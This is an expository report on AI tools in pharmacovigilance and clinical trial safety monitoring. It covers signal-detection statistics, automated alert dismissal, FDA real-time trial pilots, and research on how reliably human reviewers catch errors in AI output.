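In *Trust but Verify* (2024), Ball and colleagues reviewed about a decade of FDA work on AI for assessing reports about marketed drugs, and examined why the agency's safety reviewers had accepted some algorithms and not others. They concluded that acceptance depended mainly on whether reviewers found an algorithm trustworthy. That trust was hard to establish for causality assessment, because nobody has properly described how clinicians reach a conclusion from a case report, beyond general principles such as timing and alternative causes. Without such a description, a developer cannot easily show that software follows the right reasoning, whichever model it uses.

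Ball and colleagues called for better ways to measure an algorithm's uncertainty, reproducible results, and a clear account of causal reasoning from individual cases. They thought these were necessary even with large language models. The models of 2024 have since been replaced, but better models do not fill the last of these gaps, because medicine itself lacks a clear account of how experts reason.

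A language model can use evidence from free text, whereas the Bayesian network needs it in separate fields. It can read in a nurse's note that participant 0562 "took a few extra" paracetamol for her back, and connect this with her liver problem. It can also argue equally fluently that the paracetamol or the trial drug was to blame. A safety physician who sees only one of these arguments may find it more convincing than the evidence warrants.

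A sponsor can test the model's judgment with altered copies of a case. The model's conclusion should change if the participant took 20 paracetamol tablets a day in one copy and none in another, but not if only her participant number or the order of the documents differs. Running an identical case ten times would show how often the answer varies when nothing in the case has changed. None of these tests requires knowing the true cause, so they still work when experts disagree about it.

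Even a model that passed those tests would be safer as a second reader than as a judge. The sponsor's physician could record her assessment first. The software could then flag serious events that both she and the investigator had judged unrelated but that it would attribute to the drug, and another physician would reread those. If the software flagged 30 of a trial's 300 serious events, rereading them at half an hour each would take 15 hours. Used this way, the software can add suspicions but not dismiss them, and the sponsor keeps the protection of the ICH rule even where US law does not require it.

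## Detecting safety signals across many patients

Participant 0562's physicians may never find out whether the trial drug injured her liver. But if similar injuries keep appearing in other people who take the drug, the pattern can be informative even when each case is ambiguous. Software has counted such patterns for decades. Newer systems also select which drugs to compare and suggest which patterns to dismiss. A wrong dismissal is hard to notice because nobody then reads the reports.

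### From a count to a decision

A safety signal is information suggesting a new or changed drug risk that warrants investigation. Companies and regulators name and order the stages of this work somewhat differently, but they usually include these five stages.

| Stage | What software can compute | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | How often a drug and an event appear together in reports, compared with other drugs | How unusual a pair must be to raise an alert |
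| Triage | A ranking by seriousness, novelty and growth in the number of reports | Which alerts to examine first, and which to close |
| Validation | A list of the reports, with dates, other drugs and missing details | Whether the reports hold enough evidence to justify a full evaluation |
| Evaluation | Event rates in trials and health records | Whether the drug probably causes the event, in whom and how often |
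| Action | How many users a restriction would affect | Whether to add a warning, require blood tests, restrict the drug or withdraw it |

The last decision depends on what the drug treats as well as on the evidence of harm. A one-in-a-thousand risk of liver failure would probably end the sale of a sleeping pill, but doctors might accept the same risk from a drug for an otherwise fatal cancer.

Most alerts never get that far. A safety scientist may close one within minutes because the product label already lists the event, or because the reports all describe a symptom of the disease the drug treats.

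### The proportional reporting ratio

One of the simplest detection statistics, the proportional reporting ratio, compares the share of a drug's reports that mention an event with the share among reports for other drugs. In this invented example, the event is liver injury.

| | Liver injury | Other events | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Other drugs | 100 | 49,900 | 50,000 |

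Liver injury makes up 2 per cent of reports for the drug (20 of 1,000) and 0.2 per cent of reports for other drugs (100 of 50,000), so the ratio is 10.

Two reports out of 100 would also give a ratio of 10, but with far less evidence. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 16 with 20 reports, and from about 2.5 to 40 with two. Analysts therefore usually set a minimum number of reports as well as a minimum ratio. One common rule requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a statistical test result that makes chance an unlikely explanation.

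A program that tests enough pairs of drugs and events still produces some alerts by chance. If it tested 10,000 pairs with no real risk, about 250 would have a confidence interval entirely above 1.

The ratio is calculated from the number of reports, not the number of people taking the drug, so it changes with people's reporting habits. A ratio of 10 therefore does not mean that people who take the drug are ten times as likely to injure their livers. Suppose a newspaper article about headaches prompts another 4,000 headache reports for the drug. Liver injury now makes up 20 of the drug's 5,000 reports and the ratio drops to 2, although the drug is as harmful to the liver as before. Publicity about liver injury would raise the ratio. Duplicate reports and inconsistent coding also distort it.

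The choice of comparison drugs can matter even more. If the drug treats a disease that damages the liver, its users would have more liver injuries on any treatment. The ratio is only 1.3 when the drug is compared with others for the same disease, which have 30 liver injuries in 2,000 reports.

The ratio is therefore useful for deciding which reports to read first. The people who read them also look for evidence elsewhere to judge whether the drug causes the injury. A low ratio does not prove that a drug is safe either, since the headache reports would have moved this drug down the list.

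### Dismissing alerts automatically

Use case F in the CIOMS appendix describes an attempt to automate two parts of this work. The researchers used the FDA's FAERS database to study galcanezumab, a migraine drug that blocks a signalling molecule called CGRP. Their framework chose the comparison drugs and looked for alerts that other medicines could explain.

1. A program uses a standard drug classification to find drugs of the same type as galcanezumab, and a drug database to find other types of drug for the same condition. The comparisons included erenumab, which acts on the same pathway, and the older drugs topiramate and amitriptyline.
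2. It calculates which events galcanezumab's reports mention unusually often compared with each of these drugs.
3. A conditional inference tree, a statistical method that repeatedly splits data into contrasting groups, identifies other medicines that appear in the two sets of reports at clearly different rates.
4. The researchers check whether the US product labels of those medicines list the event.
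5. The program removes the reports with such a medicine and repeats the calculation. If the imbalance is gone, the framework dismisses the alert.

Comparing galcanezumab only with other drugs that block CGRP would hide constipation as a side effect if they all caused it. Also including migraine drugs of another type avoids this and reduces the risk of attributing the effects of migraine to galcanezumab.

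| Comparison drug | Alerts dismissed | Estimated reduction in cases to review for the remaining alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Erenumab | 20.0 per cent | 15.3 per cent |
| Topiramate | 14.3 per cent | 25.4 per cent |
| Amitriptyline | 13.3 per cent | 26.4 per cent |

These savings are useful, but the absolute numbers may be small. The percentages fit one alert in five, one in seven and two in fifteen, but larger multiples would fit equally well. CIOMS also reports an 86 per cent success rate for automatically choosing comparison drugs, but does not define success.

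The results measure how much work the framework saved but do not show whether it dismissed alerts correctly, and the researchers wanted further validation. Medical experts reviewed the framework's output during the study. CIOMS expects a human expert to become accountable for the method if a company puts it into routine use, but it does not describe a routine for rereading dismissed alerts.

Such a routine would be worthwhile, because a label that lists an event does not show that the medicine caused it in a particular patient. Paracetamol's label mentions liver injury, so the framework would remove a report like participant 0562's, even though her physicians cannot tell which drug was responsible. Suppose a new drug has five reports of liver injury among its first 250, and three of the five patients also took paracetamol. If the comparison figures stay the same, removing those three reports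 lowers the ratio from 10 to about 4. It also leaves only two reports, below the common minimum of three, so the alert disappears. If the new drug made paracetamol more toxic, the framework would have discarded the reports that could reveal it.

A company could test for this on old data. It would take drug reactions that are now well established, give the framework only the reports that existed before anyone recognised those reactions, and count how many it dismissed. In routine use, a physician could read every dismissal that involves a serious event. If the framework dismissed 150 of 1,000 alerts a year, reading all 150 at 20 minutes each would take 50 hours.

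### Rare events and average performance

A tool can be highly accurate overall and still miss the reports that matter most. Suppose a program sorts 10,000 incoming reports into those a physician should read soon and those that can wait, and it sorts 9,900 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 99 per cent, even if its 100 errors include all eight reports of a new and fatal reaction. Catching those eight would have raised its accuracy only to 99.08 per cent, a difference that is easy to miss in a performance summary.

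Kjoersvik and Bate (2022) consider this problem in *Black Swan Events and Intelligent Automation for Routine Safety Surveillance*, which concerns the intake and processing of reports, the stage before signal detection. They take the term "black swan" from the writer Nassim Taleb, who uses it for an event that nobody predicted, that has severe and widespread consequences, and that looks predictable afterwards. Machine learning seems a poor fit for such events because a model learns from the past.

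Kjoersvik and Bate think this worry is partly mistaken. A medically unprecedented event can still produce reports that look ordinary as data. The first reports of limb defects after thalidomide, for example, would have named a patient, a drug and an event, as other reports do, and software that only had to extract those facts might have handled them well. They also argue that developers can make their systems robust to unusual data if they plan for it from the start.

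The argument is convincing for extraction but weaker for triage. A model that ranks alerts by their resemblance to earlier confirmed signals would tend to put a new kind of signal near the bottom. A company can reduce this risk with fixed rules that override the ranking, for instance by sending every death and every case of liver failure on a recently approved drug to a physician. It should also report the tool's recall for such events separately from its overall accuracy. The estimate will be imprecise because there will be few such events, but overall accuracy mostly reflects common events such as headaches and would not show whether the tool misses these.

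### Comparing the arms of a trial

A trial avoids many of these difficulties because the ratio compares people rather than reports, and random assignment makes the groups similar. The cholesterol trial had 600 people in each group, with six serious liver injuries on the drug and one on placebo, so the risk was six times as high on the drug.

Small numbers are still a problem. Even if the drug had no effect on the liver, seven injuries would split at least this unevenly, in one direction or the other, in about one trial in eight. And 600 participants would have only a 6 per cent chance of including even one case of a reaction that affects one person in 10,000. The first evidence of such a reaction may come from the reports that doctors and patients send after approval.

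Blinding limits who may compare the drug and placebo groups. Suppose the sponsor's medical monitor sees seven liver injuries among 1,200 participants but not how many occurred in each group. If she expected two, she has reason to worry, but the excess could be chance. Even sophisticated software has the same limitation if it has access only to the blinded data. If it had the treatment codes, the sponsor's staff might infer from an alert about liver injury which way the results were going. They could then, even unintentionally, treat or assess participants differently.

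Under US rules, a sponsor must send the FDA an expedited report if an analysis across participants shows that a serious event occurs more often on the drug than in the control group. Someone therefore has to compare the groups without revealing the results to the people who run the trial. The sponsor can give this work to a separate safety group or to the data monitoring committee.

### Whether to stop a trial

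An independent statistician usually prepares the unblinded tables for the data monitoring committee, which then meets without the sponsor's trial staff to decide what to recommend.

Part of this process already follows formulas. If a committee tested for a difference at five evenly spaced meetings, accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the overall chance of a false alarm would be about 14 per cent. Researchers therefore set statistical boundaries in advance that require stronger evidence at each meeting than a single test would. A program can calculate whether the results have crossed a boundary, but committees normally treat the boundary as guidance.

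For example, suppose the tables show six liver injuries on the drug and one on placebo, but also 14 heart attacks on the drug and 22 on placebo. Both differences could be due to chance. The members would want to know whether the liver patients recovered, whether a blood test could have given earlier warning, and whether another trial of a similar drug has found the same thing. They might recommend blood tests every two weeks instead of stopping the trial. Stopping would protect the current participants from further liver injuries, but then nobody might ever learn whether the drug prevents heart attacks.

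A formula could make this decision if someone first specified how many prevented heart attacks would justify one serious liver injury. This would make decisions consistent and require the sponsor to state its values before seeing any results. However, the formula could weigh only the harms and benefits its designers had thought of, while a committee can also respond to a type of injury nobody anticipated.

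Early-phase cancer trials have used formulas of this kind for decades, in a narrower role. In the common "3+3" design, three participants receive a dose. If none has a severe toxic effect, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, three more receive the same dose, and if two or more do, the trial stops increasing the dose. The rule is simple enough to apply without a computer, but physicians still have to judge whether each illness was a toxic effect of the drug.

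ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, has the closest thing to a current plan for automating part of the committee's work. On 30 September 2026 it launched SURPASS, a programme to develop trials that analyse their data continuously and adapt as they run. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs* (2026) lists three goals: simulating trials before they start, automating their launch and operation, and analysing their data with an "always-valid" method, which usually means one that controls the rate of false alarms however often someone looks at the results.

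This could remove one reason for committees to meet only at fixed intervals. Committees would still have to decide how to weigh a liver injury against a heart attack, and it is not clear from the stated goals who would approve a change to a trial. Proposals to ARPA-H are at an early stage, with summaries due on 30 November 2026, so applicants may still suggest very different roles for people.

### The FDA's real-time trials

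The FDA is testing a faster way to see safety data. On 28 April 2026 it announced two trials designed to give it data while they are still running. AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE is a phase II trial in people with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is a phase Ib trial in small cell lung cancer. At the time of the announcement, the FDA had received and validated signals from TRAVERSE, while Amgen was still choosing its final sites.

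Normally the FDA sees results only after site staff have copied the data and the sponsor has analysed them. In the new arrangement, a platform run by Paradigm Health sends selected results directly to the FDA. The FDA and each sponsor agreed in advance on the reporting criteria. The FDA uses "signal" more broadly than is usual in pharmacovigilance, because the shared results also cover whether the treatment works.

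None of this necessarily requires AI. According to Becaris Publishing, an algorithm compares the data with the predefined criteria, and the platform sends only the relevant results to the sponsor and the FDA. A fixed rule could select those results, such as one that reports every participant whose liver enzymes exceed five times the upper limit of normal. A language model might help if the platform had to find events in doctors' notes. The FDA's announcement credits progress in "AI and data science" only in general terms and does not identify an AI model that selects the signals, although the law firm Dechert presents the trials as an example of the agency's own use of AI.

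The announcement also does not specify who would decide what to do about a worrying result, how quickly the FDA scientists able to view it would have to respond, or whether software could act on it. Without new rules, investigators, sponsors and data monitoring committees keep their existing duties.

In *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot*, Schell quotes Sarah Moeller, an inspection consultant, who objects that real-time sharing does not ensure that anyone has monitored or queried the data, or that a data monitoring committee has reviewed them. Direct transfer would have avoided the copying error in participant 0417's date of onset, but the FDA might have seen her enzyme result before anyone had asked about the antibiotic.

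Schell reports that critics also fear pressure to react too early. That fear is reasonable when events are few. In a trial with two equal groups, chance alone would put the first three liver injuries in the same group one time in four.

Blinding would complicate this approach if the FDA extended it to large late-stage trials, as it hopes to do. FDA reviewers might see an imbalance that the data monitoring committee had decided to watch for another month. Even a call from the agency to the sponsor could then reveal something about the results. The FDA and the committee would need to agree beforehand on who sees each group's data separately and who may contact the sponsor.

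### The planned AI pilot

The FDA announced a second project on the same day, which it described as a broader pilot of real-time trials. The formal notice, FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), is more explicitly about AI. The pilot would examine whether AI can make early trials more efficient, improve safety monitoring and help choose doses, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*.

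Choosing a dose is a safety decision because too high a dose may injure the next participant. But the notice is a request for advice and sets no rule about who must make such decisions. The law firm Crowell, writing on Mondaq, explains that the FDA asks how to assess whether an AI system is reliable and safe, and how well different groups of people can understand it. The agency also asks how to measure the quality of the resulting decisions. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, lists participant safety and AI system performance as separate headings for evaluation. That separation is sensible because a model could predict toxic effects accurately without making participants safer if its warnings arrived too late or physicians ignored them.

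The pilot's progress is uncertain. The FDA planned to publish the selection criteria in July and choose participants in August. By early June, the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had both left the agency, Schell reports, and the FDA had extended the deadline for comments by a month, to 29 June. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* describes requests from companies and academics for clearer aims, specific metrics and a governance structure. The FDA does not seem to have announced any participants since. (The Expedited IND Pilot, for which the FDA (2026) began accepting applications in September, is a different programme that aims to shorten the time before a drug's first trial in people.)

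If the pilot goes ahead, the FDA could have physicians choose each dose before seeing the software's recommendation, as with causality assessments, and find out what happened to participants when the two doses differed. An early trial may have only a few dozen participants, so the agency would have to combine results from several trials to learn much about severe reactions.

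## How reliably people catch the errors of automated systems

Most of the safeguards for these tools depend on someone noticing the software's errors. Suppose a sponsor's software produces 100,000 outputs, such as coded terms and extracted dates, and 100 of them are wrong. If people review every output and catch 60 per cent of the errors, they correct 60 and leave 40 in the database. At 20 seconds per output, the review takes about 556 hours, or more than nine hours for each error caught.

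This calculation assumes that reviewers never introduce errors into correct outputs. If they wrongly changed one correct output in 1,000, they would add about 100 errors, and the database would contain about 140 errors instead of the original 100. When software is rarely wrong, review therefore helps only if reviewers are very reluctant to change outputs without good reason.

Whether 60 per cent is realistic depends on the task. The best evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers knew when the AI was wrong. Most of these tested physicians making diagnoses, and few involved trial staff.

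### Accepting wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of automation bias. People may act on wrong advice, or they may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. A medical monitor makes the first kind of error if she approves a draft query that names the wrong antibiotic, and the second if she misses participant 0417's unexplained antibiotic because the software raised no query about it. Most experiments test only whether people act on wrong advice.

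In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9 per cent with the unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

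Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the physicians did equally well on the rest, the flawed advice lowered their scores by about 28 points on the cases it affected. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants did. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better with no AI. But it suggests that a training course is not enough to protect reviewers.

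Experience gives people some protection against the errors of automated systems. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

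A sponsor could easily recreate these conditions by accident, since a coding tool that does well in its first month will earn the same kind of trust. But no sponsor would knowingly use a tool that was wrong 30 per cent of the time. Rating a mammogram also takes more judgement than checking a date against a hospital letter, so data managers would probably be less swayed by wrong suggestions than the radiologists were.

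### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

A more recent experiment found more resistance to wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After recording their own answer to a question, they saw a language model's answer and its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

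In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these (64.6 per cent), close to the 60 per cent in the opening example. The citations made a large difference.

| How the physician judged the citations for a wrong AI answer | Kept the correct answer |
|---|---|
| No source supported it | 23 of 25 (92.0 per cent) |
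| At least one source supported it | 8 of 23 (34.8 per cent) |

This matters for trial software because developers often link answers to their sources to speed up review. RECTIFIER links to passages in the notes, and the GPT-4 extraction tool in the CIOMS report highlights key terms in the source document. A link helps a reviewer who reads the passage critically, but a passage about the right topic can make a wrong answer seem correct. For instance, the discharge letter might mention both 2 June and 13 June, and the software might highlight the wrong date. The numbers in the table are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder.

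Explanations do not reliably help people catch errors either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate even when they saw a visual explanation of it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Staff are therefore more likely to accept a faulty summary of a 40-page hospital record than a faulty MedDRA term.

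### Errors that people and software share

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a tool in routine use should be. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial with a more realistic error rate. Pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI, and the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3 per cent.

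The final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one in 93 of those 120 readings. In 81 of the 93, the diagnosis had also been wrong without AI, so a correct diagnosis became incorrect in only 12. That small number is reassuring about automation bias, but human review looks much less reassuring as a safeguard, because the pathologists missed 78 per cent of the AI's errors, mostly in cases that they found difficult anyway.

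The same thing could happen in trial data work. A coder who does not recognise slow clotting as a warning sign will not notice when software leaves it out. Reviewers add the most protection when they have knowledge that is missing from the software.

### Checking drafts and documents

Reviewing a drafted text is closer to what data managers do with queries and safety staff do with case narratives. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At that rate, reviewers in the opening example would miss 67 errors instead of 40.

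*For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. These errors are probably easier to catch because a misheard word often makes a sentence absurd. Omissions are harder to spot, according to the review, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a note, compared with the 20 seconds assumed for confirming a coded term.

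Only one of these experiments involved trial staff. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) had 13 clinical research coordinators extract information from trial protocols. The coordinators finished at least 40 per cent faster with AI and strongly preferred it. The software was 87.8 per cent accurate, so about one item in eight needed correction. The speed and preference results do not show how many of those errors the coordinators missed. All three researchers work for the company that developed the tool.

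In the real consultations studied in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of physicians who had not. The researchers see this as strong evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a mistake, since physicians who ignored the chatbot would also have written ordinary notes.

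### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists have studied this low-prevalence effect mostly in visual tasks, such as finding a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In the original experiment, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, reducing the share of images with a target from 50 to 1 per cent raised the share of missed targets from 7 to 30 per cent.

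People miss targets more often when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people demand much more evidence before they report a rare target, but found no consistent evidence that people become worse at telling targets from everything else. A coder who has just approved 500 correct terms may therefore notice that the next one looks odd but assume it is probably fine.

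Other researchers emphasise attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for common or rare targets. They attribute most missed rare targets to mind wandering. The two explanations are compatible, since a reviewer can be both inattentive and reluctant to raise an alarm.

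Professionals do not seem to be immune to the effect, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. They also found signs that small studies exaggerate the effect. Most of the experiments put targets in 2 to 5 per cent of images and few went below 1 per cent, so researchers know less about error rates as low as 1 in 1,000. None of the experiments directly tested people who compare text with text. These people are probably affected too, but the evidence does not support using the 30 per cent figure in a risk assessment for MedDRA coding.

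AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, concludes that if a clinical AI model rarely errs, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few errors it makes. A more accurate model can still leave fewer errors after review. Suppose an update reduces the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and reviewers who used to catch 80 per cent of errors now catch only 60 per cent. Of 100,000 outputs, 40 would remain wrong instead of 200, although reviewers would catch only 60 errors instead of 800.

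### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The comparison is between the team and whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, so a team can do worse than the AI and still do better than the person. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most likely to succeed where people outperformed the AI and in tasks that involve creating content. Where the AI was better, people tended to overrule it at the wrong moments. Most of the experiments predate today's language models.

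Later trials with language models had similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians with AI again did not clearly outperform the AI alone. A newer meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues found that clinicians generally do better with a language model than without one, but the effects varied and the risk of bias was substantial.

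The experiment by Chanda and colleagues also fits this pattern. Their published counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5 per cent), compared with 82.6 per cent for the physicians who used it. In the Octozi experiment, too, reviewers found a smaller share of discrepancies than the software did alone, although they raised fewer false alarms.

A higher average score for the software justifies removing human reviewers only if all errors matter equally. Reviewers who mistakenly change ten harmless terms but notice one unreported hospital admission lower the average and still make participants safer. To decide whether to keep reviewers, a sponsor needs to measure the staff alone, the software alone and both together on the same records, and to count serious errors separately.

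### How many outputs to sample

A sponsor can estimate how often software is wrong by checking a random sample of its outputs. If exactly 1 output in 1,000 is wrong, the chance that a sample of 3,000 contains no error is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. A sponsor that checks 3,000 outputs and finds no error can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent. If it finds one error, it needs a sample of about 4,700 to make the same claim.

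Even a tool with a true error rate of 0.05 per cent, half the permitted rate, would have only about a 22 per cent chance of passing this test, which requires a sample of 3,000 with no errors. A sponsor that expects occasional errors should plan for a larger sample from the start.

The calculation also assumes that whoever checks the sample catches every error in it. If she catches only 60 per cent, she must check about 5,000 outputs and find no errors to support the same claim. This is a good reason for people to do the sampled work from scratch instead of confirming what the software did. Checking 3,000 outputs at a minute each would take 50 hours, compared with 556 hours for full review. But checking a sample only measures the errors, and almost all of them stay in the data unless the result leads someone to fix the tool.

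Even a perfectly random sample can miss the most dangerous errors if they are rare. If 1 output in 20,000 omits a serious adverse event, 100,000 outputs would contain about five such omissions, but a random sample of 3,000 of them would have an 86 per cent chance of containing none.

### What makes review more effective

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that vigilance alone is an unreliable protection and that designers should help people stay vigilant. Toro-Tobon and colleagues go further in *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, 2026). They object that relying on clinicians to oversee AI shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who already lack time and attention. Their objection applies equally to a data manager with 2,000 draft queries to approve by Friday. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical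 AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes the legal scholar Price's modest short-term proposal to give the people in the loop clear and limited roles, with training and institutional support.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites visual search studies in which the low-prevalence effect persisted despite a forced delay before answering or live feedback on which parts of an image a person had not yet looked at. Having a second person search gave mixed results. In data extraction for systematic reviews, a second person reduces errors but does not eliminate them, according to *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, which puts a single person's error rate at between 15 and more than 40 per cent. A second reader is therefore often worth having even where no AI is involved.

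The next table compares other remedies, using the 9,000 adverse events from the earlier coding example, 300 of which are now assumed to be serious. Coding an event takes a minute, and confirming a suggested code takes 20 seconds. All times are illustrative, and those in the table are in addition to the 50 hours needed to confirm every code.

| Remedy | Extra staff time | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
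| Coder chooses a term before seeing the software's | 100 hours for all events, about 3 for the serious ones | Moderate, from experiments with physicians |
| 90 planted errors, at five minutes each to prepare | 8 hours | Good in visual search, untested on trial data |
| Two people independently code a random sample of 300 | 10 hours | Statistical, and it measures errors without preventing them |
| A second person spends two minutes on each serious event | 10 hours | Mostly reasoning |
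| A person reads 450 cases where a second model disagrees | 7.5 hours, plus computing | Promising, from one trial and tests of data extraction |
| A manager reviews how often coders override the software | About 1 hour | None as a remedy, useful as a warning |

#### Judging before seeing the software's answer

People deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The researchers had not expected to see this so clearly in experienced clinicians. But answering first does not fully protect physicians, since those in the study by Chanda and colleagues did so and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of 48 cases. Both orders helped in the trial by Everett and colleagues, which suggests that the order matters less in some settings.

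The main drawback is that the reviewer does the whole task herself, so the automation saves no labour. The extra work is easy to justify for causality assessments and serious events, which are few, but not for 6,000 reports of headache and nausea.

#### Planting known errors

Airport security systems insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell screeners when they find one. Becker and colleagues tested the same idea with 102 students who searched for the letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays with known targets, followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

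When the students had to look for two letters, the benefit was greatest for the letter the researchers planted most often. A sponsor that plants only impossible dates may therefore train its staff to find only impossible dates. It should also plant the errors it most wants caught, such as missing hospital admissions and plausible but wrong drug names. The software could show these planted errors in the reviewers' work queue without writing them to the trial database, so that no invented event enters the analysis.

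Caruso and colleagues found a stronger low-prevalence effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because most of the messages confirmed that nothing was there. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common. Reviewers should perhaps hear about the planted errors they found or missed, but not receive confirmation after each correct approval.

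Planted errors also show how well the review works. If a coder catches 30 of 50, her detection rate is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Few sponsors seem to publish this rate, although any claim that human review makes a tool safe depends on it.

#### Choosing which outputs to check

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, while a risk-weighted sample finds more of the errors that matter. A sponsor needs both, since a sample of only serious events would reveal little about the other 8,700. Babaeipour and colleagues used a similar combination to prepare the correct answers for their test, having people review a random subset as well as the cases where an AI judge had low confidence.

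The software's confidence in its outputs can be misleading, as it was in the translation study by Hakim and colleagues. The seriousness of an event does not depend on that confidence, so it is a safer basis for selecting outputs to review, provided the software did not also decide which events were serious.

#### A second model as checker

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* provides the strongest evidence for this remedy, from a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. As in the earlier trial in Pakistan, the physicians diagnosed six cases with AI advice, here from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher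 (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). It is unclear how much of the gain came from the traffic light, because the group received both aids together.

Two models can also do the same work separately, with a person reviewing the cases where they disagree. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that accuracy in data extraction rose from about 80 per cent with a single model to 94 per cent where two models agreed, while invented content fell from about 2.5 to 0.25 per cent. Those models were from 2024, but newer ones still share some weaknesses. When researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 together on orthopaedic studies, neither model was fully correct in about 16 per cent of fields for some types of information, such as details of the surgery, compared with less than 10 per cent for others. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* found that most of the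 faults were omissions of minor details.

In the remaining 16 per cent or so of those fields, neither answer was fully correct. If both models had made the same mistake, they would have agreed, and no one would have checked. A second model is cheap enough to run on every output, but people should still review serious events when the models agree.

#### Measuring how often people override the software

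Most systems can easily record how often a coder overrides the software's suggestions. A coder who overrides 0.5 per cent of suggestions may be using an excellent tool or approving most of them without reading them. Independently checking a sample of the software's original suggestions can show which. If 2 per cent of them were wrong, the coder is catching at most a quarter of the errors.

If the override rate drops by half after six months without a software update, the coder has probably become less attentive, or the incoming reports have become easier. A manager should look into the change but not set a target for overrides, because a coder can meet a target by changing terms that were already right.

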